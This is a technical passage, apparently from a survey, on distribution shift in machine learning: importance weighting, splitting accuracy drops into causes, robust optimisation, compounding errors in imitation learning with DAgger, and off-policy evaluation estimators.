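For large pretrained models, the length of training largely determines whether weights matter. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. Practitioners usually fine-tune it for three or four epochs, but the predictions of the more heavily weighted models took over 100 epochs to settle, so the weights would still have had an effect at the usual stopping point. Language-model pretraining also normally stops long before the model fits all its data. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes weighting as one of the most prominent tools for optimising training data. During pretraining, developers weight individual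 texts or whole domains, such as code or news. Some try different mixtures on small models and use the best for a large one. *DataFlex* (2026) describes one method that gives more weight to examples with higher loss and reports faster convergence and better results.

These uses show that weights can influence large models, but they don't test the classical correction for covariate shift. Many of the methods choose weights to improve a validation score or speed up training, not to match a density ratio. The experiments on fading weights weighted examples by class or subgroup. The case that density-ratio weighting helps large networks therefore rests more on theory than on direct tests.

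### Splitting a drop in accuracy into its causes

Even weights that do influence a model can only correct a change in the inputs. To find out how much of a drop in accuracy comes from such a change, we need labelled examples from both source and target. The two-part split that Singh and colleagues used requires the source loss L_S(x) at target inputs, which the data cannot provide where the source has no examples. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this by comparing losses only on inputs common to both. They define a shared distribution with density

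s(x) ∝ p_S(x) p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x)),

which is small wherever either density is small. Writing E_s for an average over this distribution, the change in loss splits into three parts:

change in loss = (E_s[L_S] − E_S[L_S]) + E_s[L_T − L_S] + (E_T[L_T] − E_s[L_T]).

The first part measures the effect of moving from source inputs to shared inputs, the middle part the effect of a changed relation between input and output, and the last part the effect of moving from shared inputs to target inputs. For the two hospitals, the shared distribution is about 68% patients under 65 and 32% older patients. The error rate rises from 8% at the first hospital to 9.8% on the shared distribution and 12.5% at the second hospital. The middle part is zero because the error rate within each age group is the same at both hospitals.

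The source-versus-target classifier described earlier supplies the weights for estimating these averages. With equal sample sizes, a source example gets a weight proportional to P(x), the classifier's probability that x came from the target, and a target example gets one proportional to 1 − P(x). Both P(x) and 1 − P(x) lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the huge weights that the ratio P(x)/(1 − P(x)) can produce.

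Cai and colleagues tried the method on models that predict employment from US census data, where they had constructed the shifts themselves. Each diagnosis pointed to a different remedy:

- A model trained in West Virginia without data on education was 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation. Adding education and retraining in West Virginia raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%.
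- A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. The drop came mainly from inputs that were rare or absent in training, and training on more people of all ages raised the accuracy to 73%.
- A model trained on data that over-represented people aged 25 or under, but included all ages, was 69% accurate. Reweighting the existing data raised this to 80%.

Importance weighting clearly succeeded in the last case, but under favourable conditions, including a known cause of the shift and training data from every age group.

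### How often real shifts are covariate shifts

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this method to naturally occurring shifts in five datasets on US residents, traffic accidents and taxi journeys. They examined 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of the pairs, a change in the relation between inputs and labels accounted for more than half of the drop (their introduction gives 80%). The table shows seven settings, and its last column gives R² for a straight line relating target accuracy to source accuracy across thousands of model configurations. A low value means that source accuracy predicts target accuracy poorly.

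| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journey time, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
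| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Missing variables are a likely cause. The income model did not include whether people spoke English well, which may affect earnings differently in Puerto Rico and California. When Liu and colleagues added this variable, one model's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.8% to 79.7%. It made no significant difference for South Dakota, so adding a variable that helps with one target may not help with another.

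These proportions may not hold for other kinds of data. Liu and colleagues expect changed relations to be less common in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to choose the label. They also selected pairs with large drops, and large drops may have a different mix of causes from small ones.

Adjusting for measured differences between populations has also fallen short in social science experiments. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies in which 65 sites tested 25 hypotheses using common procedures. They tried to predict the result at one site from the data at another. Prediction intervals that adjusted for differences in age, gender, education and similar variables still missed the actual result too often. They also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which such differences explained less than 10%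 of the discrepancies between sites.

However, Jin and colleagues found that the remaining shift was often smaller than the shift in the observed variables when they measured both on a standardised scale. A user can therefore measure the shift in the observed variables and widen the prediction interval to match, which gave reliable intervals in Jin and colleagues' data. They limit this finding to sites that try to follow the same design. It might not hold if, for example, one site recruited students and another recruited only middle-aged people.

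Training a model on each dataset and testing it on the other can reveal a changed relation between x and y, but poor extrapolation can produce the same errors. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, instead trains two classifiers to predict which dataset an example came from, one using x alone and the other using x and y. The measure is the first classifier's log loss minus the second's on held-out data. Under covariate shift, y adds no information about the dataset once x is known, so the true difference is zero.

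In one test, Oda moved the inputs of two datasets apart without changing the relation between x and y. The score from exchanging models rose from 0.001 to 0.346, while the new measure stayed within 0.002 of zero. But a value near zero doesn't prove that the relation is unchanged. If the inputs barely overlap, x alone is enough to tell which dataset an example came from, and y can add almost no information. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), which splits accuracy drops into parts and gives confidence intervals for them, also assumes overlapping supports.

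### From WILDS to newer benchmarks

The WILDS benchmark (2021) contains ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue images from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. In later tests on WILDS, methods designed for distributional shift gave little or no improvement over ordinary training.

Cai and colleagues used their decomposition to examine one such failure, in classifying land use from satellite images. The training images were from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later. They tested DANN, which trains a network to compute features whose distribution looks the same in the training and target images. DANN reduced the part of the accuracy drop due to shifted features but increased the part due to a changed relation between features and labels, and overall it did no better than ordinary training. Making the inputs look alike can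 therefore turn a shift in inputs into a shift that weighting cannot correct.

Newer benchmarks cover tabular data, which WILDS largely left out. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compared 19 model types on 15 tasks, and none consistently beat the standard baselines. Source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81, a stronger relationship than Liu and colleagues found in most of their natural shifts. The two results are compatible if TableShift contains fewer strong changes in the relation between input and output.

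### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, does not need to know the target distribution. The user chooses a set U of distributions that the target might plausibly belong to, and training looks for the θ that minimises the worst expected loss over that set:

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(f(x; θ), y)].

In group DRO, the set contains every mixture of some known groups, so the worst case is the group with the highest loss. Suppose model A is the one from the two-hospital example, with error rates of 5% for patients under 65 and 20% for older patients, and model B has error rates of 9% and 12%. Group DRO selects B because its worst group has an error rate of 12%, compared with 20% for A. Using B instead of A lowers the overall error rate from 12.5% to 10.5% at the second hospital, which has more older patients, but raises it from 8% to 9.6% at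 the first hospital and at any other with the same mix of patients.

When the groups are unknown, the set can contain every distribution whose density ratio to the source, over inputs and outputs together, is at most 1/α. The worst expected loss is then the average loss over the fraction α of cases with the highest losses, known as the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this version cannot rank B above A. With α = 0.2, the worst fifth of cases includes all the errors, so the worst-case error rates are 8%/0.2 = 40% for A and 9.6%/0.2 = 48% for B. With a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, the ranking can differ from that of ordinary training. Another version limits the chi-squared divergence from the source, and therefore the second moment of the density ratio.

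During training, DRO in effect keeps shifting weight towards the examples with the highest losses. It has the same difficulty as fixed weights in a network that fits every training example, because when every training loss is close to zero, the worst-case loss is too. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which group DRO needed strong regularisation to have the desired effect.

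Liu and colleagues compared five DRO methods with ordinary training and other approaches in the seven settings in the table, with 200 configurations for each method. DRO was competitive for Mississippi to Hawaii, New York to Bogotá, and younger to older people, but did worse in the other four. The results varied greatly with the configuration, and improved notably when the researchers used labelled target data to choose it. Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, were competitive in six of the seven settings with ordinary training. Their accuracy dropped about as much from source to target as that of other methods, so they probably did well because they fitted the source better.

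The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expanded this comparison to 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. The type of underlying model and the choice of settings affected accuracy more than the shape or size of the set U did.

Adding labelled target examples to the training data can also help. In the income task, Liu and colleagues added 250 examples from Puerto Rico to the training data from California. Choosing these examples from a group for which the relation between input and income had changed most, such as college-educated people in certain occupations, improved accuracy more than choosing them at random.

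## How a policy's own errors change the inputs it meets

A policy that learns by imitation can cause its own covariate shift. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, supervised learning fits a policy to a record of an expert performing a task. The input x is the state, and the correct output y is the expert's action. The source distribution is the expert's state distribution, and the target distribution is the policy's own. They differ because the policy sometimes acts differently from the expert and reaches states that the expert avoids. This is covariate shift because the expert's choice in any given state stays the same, provided x includes everything the choice depends on.

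*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) traces the problem to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work on a neural network that steered a vehicle from camera images. If such a network steers slightly wrong, the camera shows the road from an angle rare in the human driver's data. The network is then more likely to err again, and the vehicle can end up off the road. In a video-game version that Bagnell describes, the error on held-out human driving data was close to the training error, but the car soon drove off the road.

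### Why the cost can grow with the square of the number of steps

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the cost of these errors can grow quadratically with the length of the task. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in a state drawn from the expert's state distribution at step t, and let ε be the average of εₜ over all steps.

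Imagine that the expert and the policy start in the same state and meet the same random events. They stay in the same states until they first choose different actions. The first disagreement therefore happens in a state that the expert also reaches, and the probability that it happens at step t is at most εₜ. From then on, the policy can cost at most 1 more than the expert per step, for T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

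extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = εT².

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is no help because the total cost over 100 steps can't exceed 100. The actual cost depends on what happens after an error. Suppose the policy errs with probability 0.01 at each step while it is on course. If it recovers at once, it spends 100 × 0.01 = 1 step off course on average. If one error puts it off course for good, the probability that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summing this over the 100 steps gives an average of about 37 steps off course.

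The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rarer. With ε = 0.001 and no recovery, the policy spends about 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course.

Partial recovery can also happen by luck. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time, using the previous item as input. During training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the model's own prediction. One error makes the later predictions wrong until another error cancels it. With an error rate of ε = 0.01 and a sequence of T = 100 items, the formula gives about 29 mistakes.

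A useless policy can also have a low error rate on the expert's states. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer et al., 2021) describes self-driving cars that learn to repeat their previous action, because human drivers usually do. If a driver switches between accelerating and braking on 2% of steps, a policy that always repeats the last action agrees with the driver 98% of the time, but once it brakes, it never accelerates again. Earlier work attributed this behaviour to a confusion of correlation with causation. Spencer and colleagues argue that when the policy observes every relevant variable, the behaviour is ordinary covariate shift, and the underlying cause is too little data or a misspecified model.

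### DAgger

If an expert is available during training, it can show the policy what to do after the policy's own mistakes. Ross and Bagnell proposed training a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from the expert's first action. It then acts for one step, the expert takes over, and the second policy learns from the expert's next action, and so on. Each policy trains on the states it will meet in use, but a thousand-step task needs a thousand policies.

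DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, trains a single policy for all steps:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can control some of the steps so that the policy spends less time in states that a better policy would never reach.

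The benefit of measuring errors on the policy's own states depends on how easily the expert could repair them. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Compare a run in which the policy controls the first t steps and the expert the rest with a run in which the policy hands over one step earlier. They differ only in who acts at step t, in a state the policy reached by itself. The difference in cost is at most u times the probability of a disagreement there. Adding these differences over all T steps gives

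extra cost ≤ uTε′,

where ε′ is the policy's average error rate on its own states. If u = 5, ε′ = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 5. But if one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, the expert can't repair it, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

The guarantee that DAgger finds a policy with a small ε′ comes from online learning, where a learner chooses a policy in each round before seeing that round's loss function. The learner's regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

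In round i of DAgger, the loss ℓᵢ(π) of any policy π measures its disagreement with the expert on the states that the current policy πᵢ visits. Retraining on all the data so far means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over past rounds. This is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means that it curves upwards in every direction. After N rounds,

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N,

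where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy over all rounds and γ_N is the regret. Each term ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is a policy's loss on its own states. Since the average of these losses is at most ε_N + γ_N, at least one of the policies must have a loss that low. Its extra cost is then at most uT(ε_N + γ_N), if the loss is at least as large as the error rate. With unlimited data in each round, the number of rounds needed to make the regret's share of this cost small grows roughly like uT.

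The guarantee does not ensure that ε_N is small. The states from all the rounds may be too varied for any policy in the model class to handle, in which case DAgger cannot find a good policy. Neural networks also generally violate the convexity assumption, although Bagnell reports that the method works remarkably well without it.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A linear model chose the steering from a 25 × 19 pixel version of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. By Bagnell's account, the kart fell off about three or four times per lap with behaviour cloning. More laps by the human expert did not help because they were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. Both methods used the same linear model,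 so the failures were caused by the states in the training data, not the model's simplicity.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned policy often got stuck right next to an obstacle because it had never seen what to do there. DAgger put Mario in that position during training and recorded what the expert would do, so the policy learned to get free. The DAgger-trained policy travelled an average of about 3,000 units on stages roughly 4,250 units long.

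The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where DAgger raised the share of correct letters from 83.6% to 85.5%. The policy read words one letter at a time, and its previous guess was the only part of the input that its errors could change.

### Why DAgger collects new labels

Importance weighting would multiply each expert example by the ratio of the policy's state distribution to the expert's. This can't help Mario next to the obstacle, because the expert was never there and so there are no examples to reweight. Even if the expert had visited such states occasionally, the weights could be large. In the example with no recovery, the policy spends 37% of its time off course. If the expert is off course 1% of the time, the average ratio in those states is 37.

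Weighting also needs samples from the target distribution, which does not exist until there is a policy. Retraining with the weights then produces a new policy with a different state distribution, so the weights are out of date.

Spencer and colleagues propose a method that repeatedly runs the current policy in a simulator, estimates the density ratio, reweights the expert's old examples, and retrains. The simulator supplies new states, but the expert doesn't have to label them. If the weighted error rate is at most ε and γ bounds the error in the estimated ratio, the extra cost is at most uT(ε + γ). Spencer and colleagues often flatten the weights, as in ordinary supervised learning.

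### How far errors really compound

Researchers disagree about how often the quadratic bound describes practice. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- **Easy:** The model class contains the expert's policy. With enough data the error rate approaches zero, so there is nothing to compound.
- **Goldilocks:** The model is misspecified, but the density ratio never exceeds some constant C. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε, and reweighting can remove the factor C.
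- **Hard:** The model is misspecified and the policy reaches states that the expert never visits. Only new labels can then prevent quadratic growth in the worst case.

Spencer and colleagues found that behaviour cloning did well on standard simulated control tasks. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 3,258 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the expert scored 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where the expert scored 4,487. They conclude that these benchmarks are in the easy regime and don't show the compounding errors that occur in real driving. They suspect that many real problems are in the Goldilocks regime, but they could not test this on their benchmarks because cloning left too little room for improvement.

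Another result seems to remove the dependence on T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that longer tasks need not be harder to imitate if training minimises the log loss (as explained in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025). The log loss is the negative log of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the expert is one of M deterministic policies, and training picks one that agrees with the expert at every step of n demonstrations. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of runs has a probability of only (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ exp(−pn) of passing this test. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that passes therefore has

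p ≤ log(M/δ)/n.

This bound does not depend on T. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, p is at most 0.017 whether the task lasts ten steps or ten thousand. If the only cost is a cost of 1 for failing the task, the extra cost is also at most 0.017. If every step can cost 1, the extra cost is at most 0.017T, which is linear in T.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which treats ε as fixed, whereas here a longer demonstration contains more labelled steps. In the worst case for compounding, where each faulty run starts with a single disagreement in an expert state, ε equals p/T, so εT² is pT. The argument requires that the model class contain the expert, as in the easy regime, and that M not grow with T. If the model is misspecified, ε may stop shrinking even with more demonstrations, and quadratic growth is possible again.

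The argument also requires the policy to match the expert's actions exactly. This is possible when the actions are game moves or words, but usually not when they are steering angles or motor forces. A policy that is always off by a thousandth of a degree has an error rate of 100%, so bounds based on the error rate are useless. The size of the error then matters, and so does whether later actions shrink or amplify it.

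Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the imitator's extra cost can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. On some problems, it is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the smallest achievable imitation error, until it reaches a cap. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for T = 100 and about 17,000 for T = 200. This happens even though the expert is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out with or without the expert's control.

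The cause is uncertainty about how the system responds. Suppose a correction a changes a robot's deviation x from its path to 0.5x + a in one possible system, and to 0.5x − a in another. The expert uses a = −x in the first and a = x in the second, so in both systems the deviation becomes −0.5x and quickly shrinks toward zero. With the wrong rule, it becomes 1.5x, and a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 within 18 steps. If the expert never leaves the path, the demonstrations are the same for both systems. Doing nothing would be safe in this example, but in the full construction a policy that did nothing would match the demonstrations poorly.

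This theorem applies to policies that are smooth, use only the current state, and add the same noise in every state. Two popular techniques in robotics break these conditions. Action chunking commits the robot to several actions at a time, and diffusion policies draw actions from a learned distribution whose shape can vary with the state. In a simulation of the hard system, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and chunking improved it further. But sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary cloning keeps errors from compounding severely if the demonstrations are spread widely enough and the expert's actions stabilise the system. But if the system can be unstable without the expert, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

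### Results on robots

Collecting data on the policy's own mistakes still helps modern robot policies. *DreamVLA* (2026) tested DAgger on four tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, and compared the resulting policy with one trained on the same number of trajectories, all from the expert. The table shows success rates over 100 trials.

| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
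| 200 expert trajectories | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| 800 expert trajectories | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
| 800 trajectories, including three DAgger rounds | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |

Quadrupling the expert data made almost no difference, as in the kart experiment. DAgger's advantage is clear on tasks 1 and 4, but the gap of 6 percentage points on task 2 could easily be due to chance.

On physical robots, a person often takes over when the robot is about to fail, instead of labelling every state it visits, and the recorded correction is added to the training data. The original theorem does not directly cover this version, but *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) found that training on such corrections worked better than training on an equal number of extra demonstrations on four robot-hand tasks. The robot can also need less help after a few rounds of training.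 In *Recova* (2026), people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round as a robot learned to draw a mahjong tile, and in none of the seven episodes in the fourth.

More expert data can also help if the demonstrations are varied enough. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), increasing the expert data from 30 to 120 hours raised a robot's success rate at folding clothes from 34% to 84%. In a separate experiment, three rounds of DAgger raised the success rate from 58% to 93%.

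When no expert is available to make corrections, lower-quality demonstrations can provide some of the states missing from the expert's data. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, combined expert data with data from weaker policies and used a classifier to give more weight to examples that resembled the expert's. They then added noise to the states of simulated robots. At the highest noise level on Hopper, the normalised score of ordinary behaviour cloning fell from 95 to 10, while their method's score fell from 94 to 62. Adding data that covered many states, even from random policies, helped more than adding only near-expert data.

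## Evaluating a policy from another policy's data

Sometimes people need to know how good a new policy is before they can run it. Off-policy evaluation estimates the expected return of a target policy from trajectories recorded under a behaviour policy, as when a clinic judges a new dosing rule from its doctors' past prescriptions. DAgger can't be used here because it has to run the new policy, but importance weighting needs only the recorded data.

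### Weighting whole trajectories

A trajectory τ is the record of one run: s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂ and so on, for T steps. If a policy π chooses the actions, the probability of the trajectory is

p_π(τ) = p(s₁) Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) p(rₜ, sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ).

The last factor describes how the environment responds to an action. Under the behaviour policy b, the probability is the same except that b replaces π. The environment's factors therefore cancel in the ratio:

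p_π(τ)/p_b(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ)/b(aₜ|sₜ) = ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T,

where ρₜ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action at step t. This is the density ratio w(x) with a whole trajectory as the input x. Multiplying each recorded return by its ratio and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the target policy's expected return, without any model of how patients respond to a dose. The estimate requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and b must give positive probability to every action that π might take.

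The weakness of this estimate is that it multiplies action ratios together. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with states arranged in a ring, where the agent moves one place clockwise or anticlockwise at each step. A clockwise move earns a reward of 1 and an anticlockwise move earns nothing. Suppose the behaviour policy moves clockwise with probability 0.578 and the target policy with probability 0.422. The action ratio is then 0.73 for a clockwise move and 1.37 for an anticlockwise one, and its second moment is 0.578 × 0.73² + 0.422 × 1.37², or about 1.1.

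The ratios at different steps are independent in this example, so their second moments multiply. The last column of the table is the effective sample size.

| Steps | Second moment of the product | Worth of 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | about 3,900 |
| 50 | 117 | about 85 |
| 100 | about 13,800 | 0.7 |
| 200 | about 190 million | 0.00005 |

A typical recorded trajectory of 100 steps has 58 clockwise moves and a weight of less than 0.01. A typical trajectory under the target policy has 42 clockwise moves and a weight of about 150, but only about one in a thousand recorded trajectories has 42 or fewer.

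As with the two bell curves, the second moment makes a typical sample look worse than it is. The rule based on the KL divergence requires about 140 trajectories at 100 steps, before any margin for fluctuations, but this number also grows exponentially, to about 19,000 at 200 steps and 2.6 million at 300. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject across several sciences, describes the same exponential growth in molecular simulation and in the training of language models.

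### Shorter products and smaller weights

An action cannot affect a reward that came before it. In *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2000), Precup, Sutton and Singh used this fact to shorten the products. Whatever has happened so far, the next action ratio averages Σₐ b(a|s) · π(a|s)/b(a|s) = 1, so leaving the later ratios out of a reward's weight does not change its expected value. Per-decision weighting therefore estimates the return as

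Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ₁ρ₂…ρₜ rₜ.

This estimate is still unbiased. In the ring, the weight on the tenth reward now has a second moment of 2.6 instead of 13,800, but the weight on the hundredth reward is as noisy as before.

Discounting can keep late rewards from making the variance grow without bound. If rewards are bounded, the standard deviation of the term for step t grows no faster than (γ√1.1)ᵗ. With γ = 0.9, each step multiplies this bound by 0.94, so the variance of the whole estimate stays bounded for any trajectory length. With γ = 0.99, each step multiplies it by 1.04, and the exponential growth returns.

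Self-normalised weighting divides each product by the average product over all recorded trajectories, which again adds some bias but lowers the variance. With a single trajectory, the weights cancel and the estimate is the behaviour policy's return on that trajectory. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the self-normalised per-decision version as the most practical of the weighting estimators. However, Liu and colleagues proved that in the ring, the mean squared error of self-normalised trajectory weighting still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

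Flattening, which replaces w with w^λ, also carries over from supervised learning. Hachiya, Akiyama, Sugiyama and Peters (2009) fitted a value function with flattened weights and chose λ by importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues had proposed for supervised learning two years earlier. The 2009 paper, *Adaptive importance sampling for value function approximation in off-policy reinforcement learning*, cites *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

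In the ring example, flattening the product of ratios with λ = ½ and rescaling gives the weights of a policy that moves clockwise half the time, midway between the target and behaviour policies. The second moment per step falls from 1.1 to 1.025, so the effective sample size of 10,000 trajectories of 100 steps rises from less than one to about 850. However, the estimated reward per step converges to 0.5, while the true figure is 0.42 for the target policy and 0.58 for the behaviour policy. Choosing λ is also harder for long trajectories, because cross-validation weights the held-out errors by the same long products of ratios, without flattening them.

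### Doubly robust estimation

Jiang and Li reduced the variance without adding bias by weighting only the errors of a fitted value function. Let Q̂(s, a) be an estimate of the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and let V̂(s) be its average over π's actions. Their estimator works backwards from the end of each trajectory:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ(rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)),

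with D equal to zero after the last step. The estimate of the return is D₁. With Q̂ = 0, it is the same as per-decision weighting.

Suppose doctors give a high dose to 20% of patients and a low dose to the rest, and a new rule would give the high dose to 50%. The action ratios are 2.5 for the high dose and 0.625 for the low dose. If the high dose always earns a reward of 10 and the low dose a reward of 8, the new rule's value is 9. The weighted reward is 25 for the high dose and 5 for the low dose, which averages 9 over the doctors' patients, with a standard deviation of 8. Suppose also that Q̂ underestimates the reward by 1 for both doses, so V̂ is 8 instead of 9. The doubly robust estimate is then 8 + 2.5 × 1 = 10.5 for the high dose and 8 + 0.625 × 1 = 8.625 for the low dose. These also average 9 over the doctors' patients, but with a standard deviation of 0.75.

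The doubly robust estimate is unbiased however bad Q̂ is, provided the action ratios are exact and Q̂ is fitted on separate data. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the data into parts and fitting Q̂ for each part on the others, so that every trajectory contributes to the estimate. They tested the method on Mountain Car, in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, using 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps. With a good split of the data, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than per-decision weighting, with or without self-normalisation, for all four target policies. Even a crude guess for Q̂ that ignored the state and action usually worked better than no Q̂.

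A perfect Q̂ removes the noise that comes from the behaviour policy's choice of actions, but not the noise from random rewards and transitions, which the products of ratios still magnify. Jiang and Li proved that if the state is the entire history so far, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect Q̂. That minimum variance contains the squared products (ρ₁…ρₜ₋₁)², so it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Avoiding this growth requires an assumption about the environment, for example that different histories can lead to the same state.

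### Weighting states instead of trajectories

If the current state contains everything that matters for the future, the estimate does not need to track how the agent got there. Define the discounted state distribution of π as

d_π(s) = (1 − γ)(Pr(s₁ = s) + γ Pr(s₂ = s) + γ² Pr(s₃ = s) + …).

The expected return times (1 − γ) is then the average reward over states drawn from d_π and actions drawn from π. With w(s) = d_π(s)/d_b(s), the weighting identity gives

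(1 − γ) × expected return = E_b[w(s) ρ(a|s) r],

where E_b is an average over recorded steps and ρ(a|s) = π(a|s)/b(a|s). Each reward now has one state ratio and one action ratio, however late it comes.

In the ring, both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so w(s) = 1. The weight on each step is 0.73 or 1.37, and its second moment is 1.1 regardless of trajectory length. The 10,000 trajectories of 100 steps contain a million steps, which are equivalent to about 909,000 steps of the target policy's own data.

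The difficulty is finding w(s). KLIEP, least-squares fitting and classifiers all need samples from both distributions, and nobody has run the target policy. Liu and colleagues instead use a balance equation, which follows from separating the first term of d_π from the rest. An agent in state s′ either started there or arrived from some earlier state s by some action a, so

d_π(s′) = (1 − γ) Pr(s₁ = s′) + γ Σ d_π(s) π(a|s) p(s′|s, a),

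with the sum over all s and a. Next, replace d_π(s) with w(s)d_b(s) and π(a|s) with ρ(a|s)b(a|s), multiply both sides by any function f(s′), and add up over s′:

E_b[w(s) f(s)] = (1 − γ) E₁[f(s)] + γ E_b[w(s) ρ(a|s) f(s′)].

E₁ is an average over starting states. Every term is an average over recorded data, so we can test a candidate w without running the target policy.

For example, suppose a robot patrols a left and a right corridor, and the behaviour policy stays or switches with equal probability at each step. The target policy would stay with probability 0.8 in the left corridor and switch with probability 0.8 in the right one. Without discounting, the term for starting states disappears. Let f be 1 in the left corridor and 0 in the right. Half of the recorded steps begin in the left corridor. A quarter of all steps stay there and another quarter enter it from the right, both with an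 action ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The balance equation is therefore

½ w(left) = ¼ × 1.6 × w(left) + ¼ × 1.6 × w(right),

which gives w(left) = 4w(right). Since the weights average 1, they are 1.6 and 0.4, so the target policy would spend 80% of its time in the left corridor.

When there are many states, Liu and colleagues choose the w that minimizes the largest violation of the balance equation over a class of test functions f. If f is the target policy's value function, the violation equals 1 − γ times the error in the estimated value. So if the class contains the value function, the error is small whenever the largest violation is small.

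The method makes assumptions that trajectory weighting does not. The recorded state must contain everything relevant to the future, the behaviour policy must visit every state, the model for w must be able to represent the true ratio, and the test functions must be rich enough to detect an incorrect ratio. If the robot's battery level affects its movements but is not recorded, the balance equation can give the wrong w, but the product of action ratios is still correct as long as the recorded action probabilities are correct.

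Liu and colleagues also need the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, removed this requirement, so the data can come from several unknown policies. They estimate the ratio for state–action pairs by minimising

½E_D[x(s, a)²] − E_π[x(s, a)],

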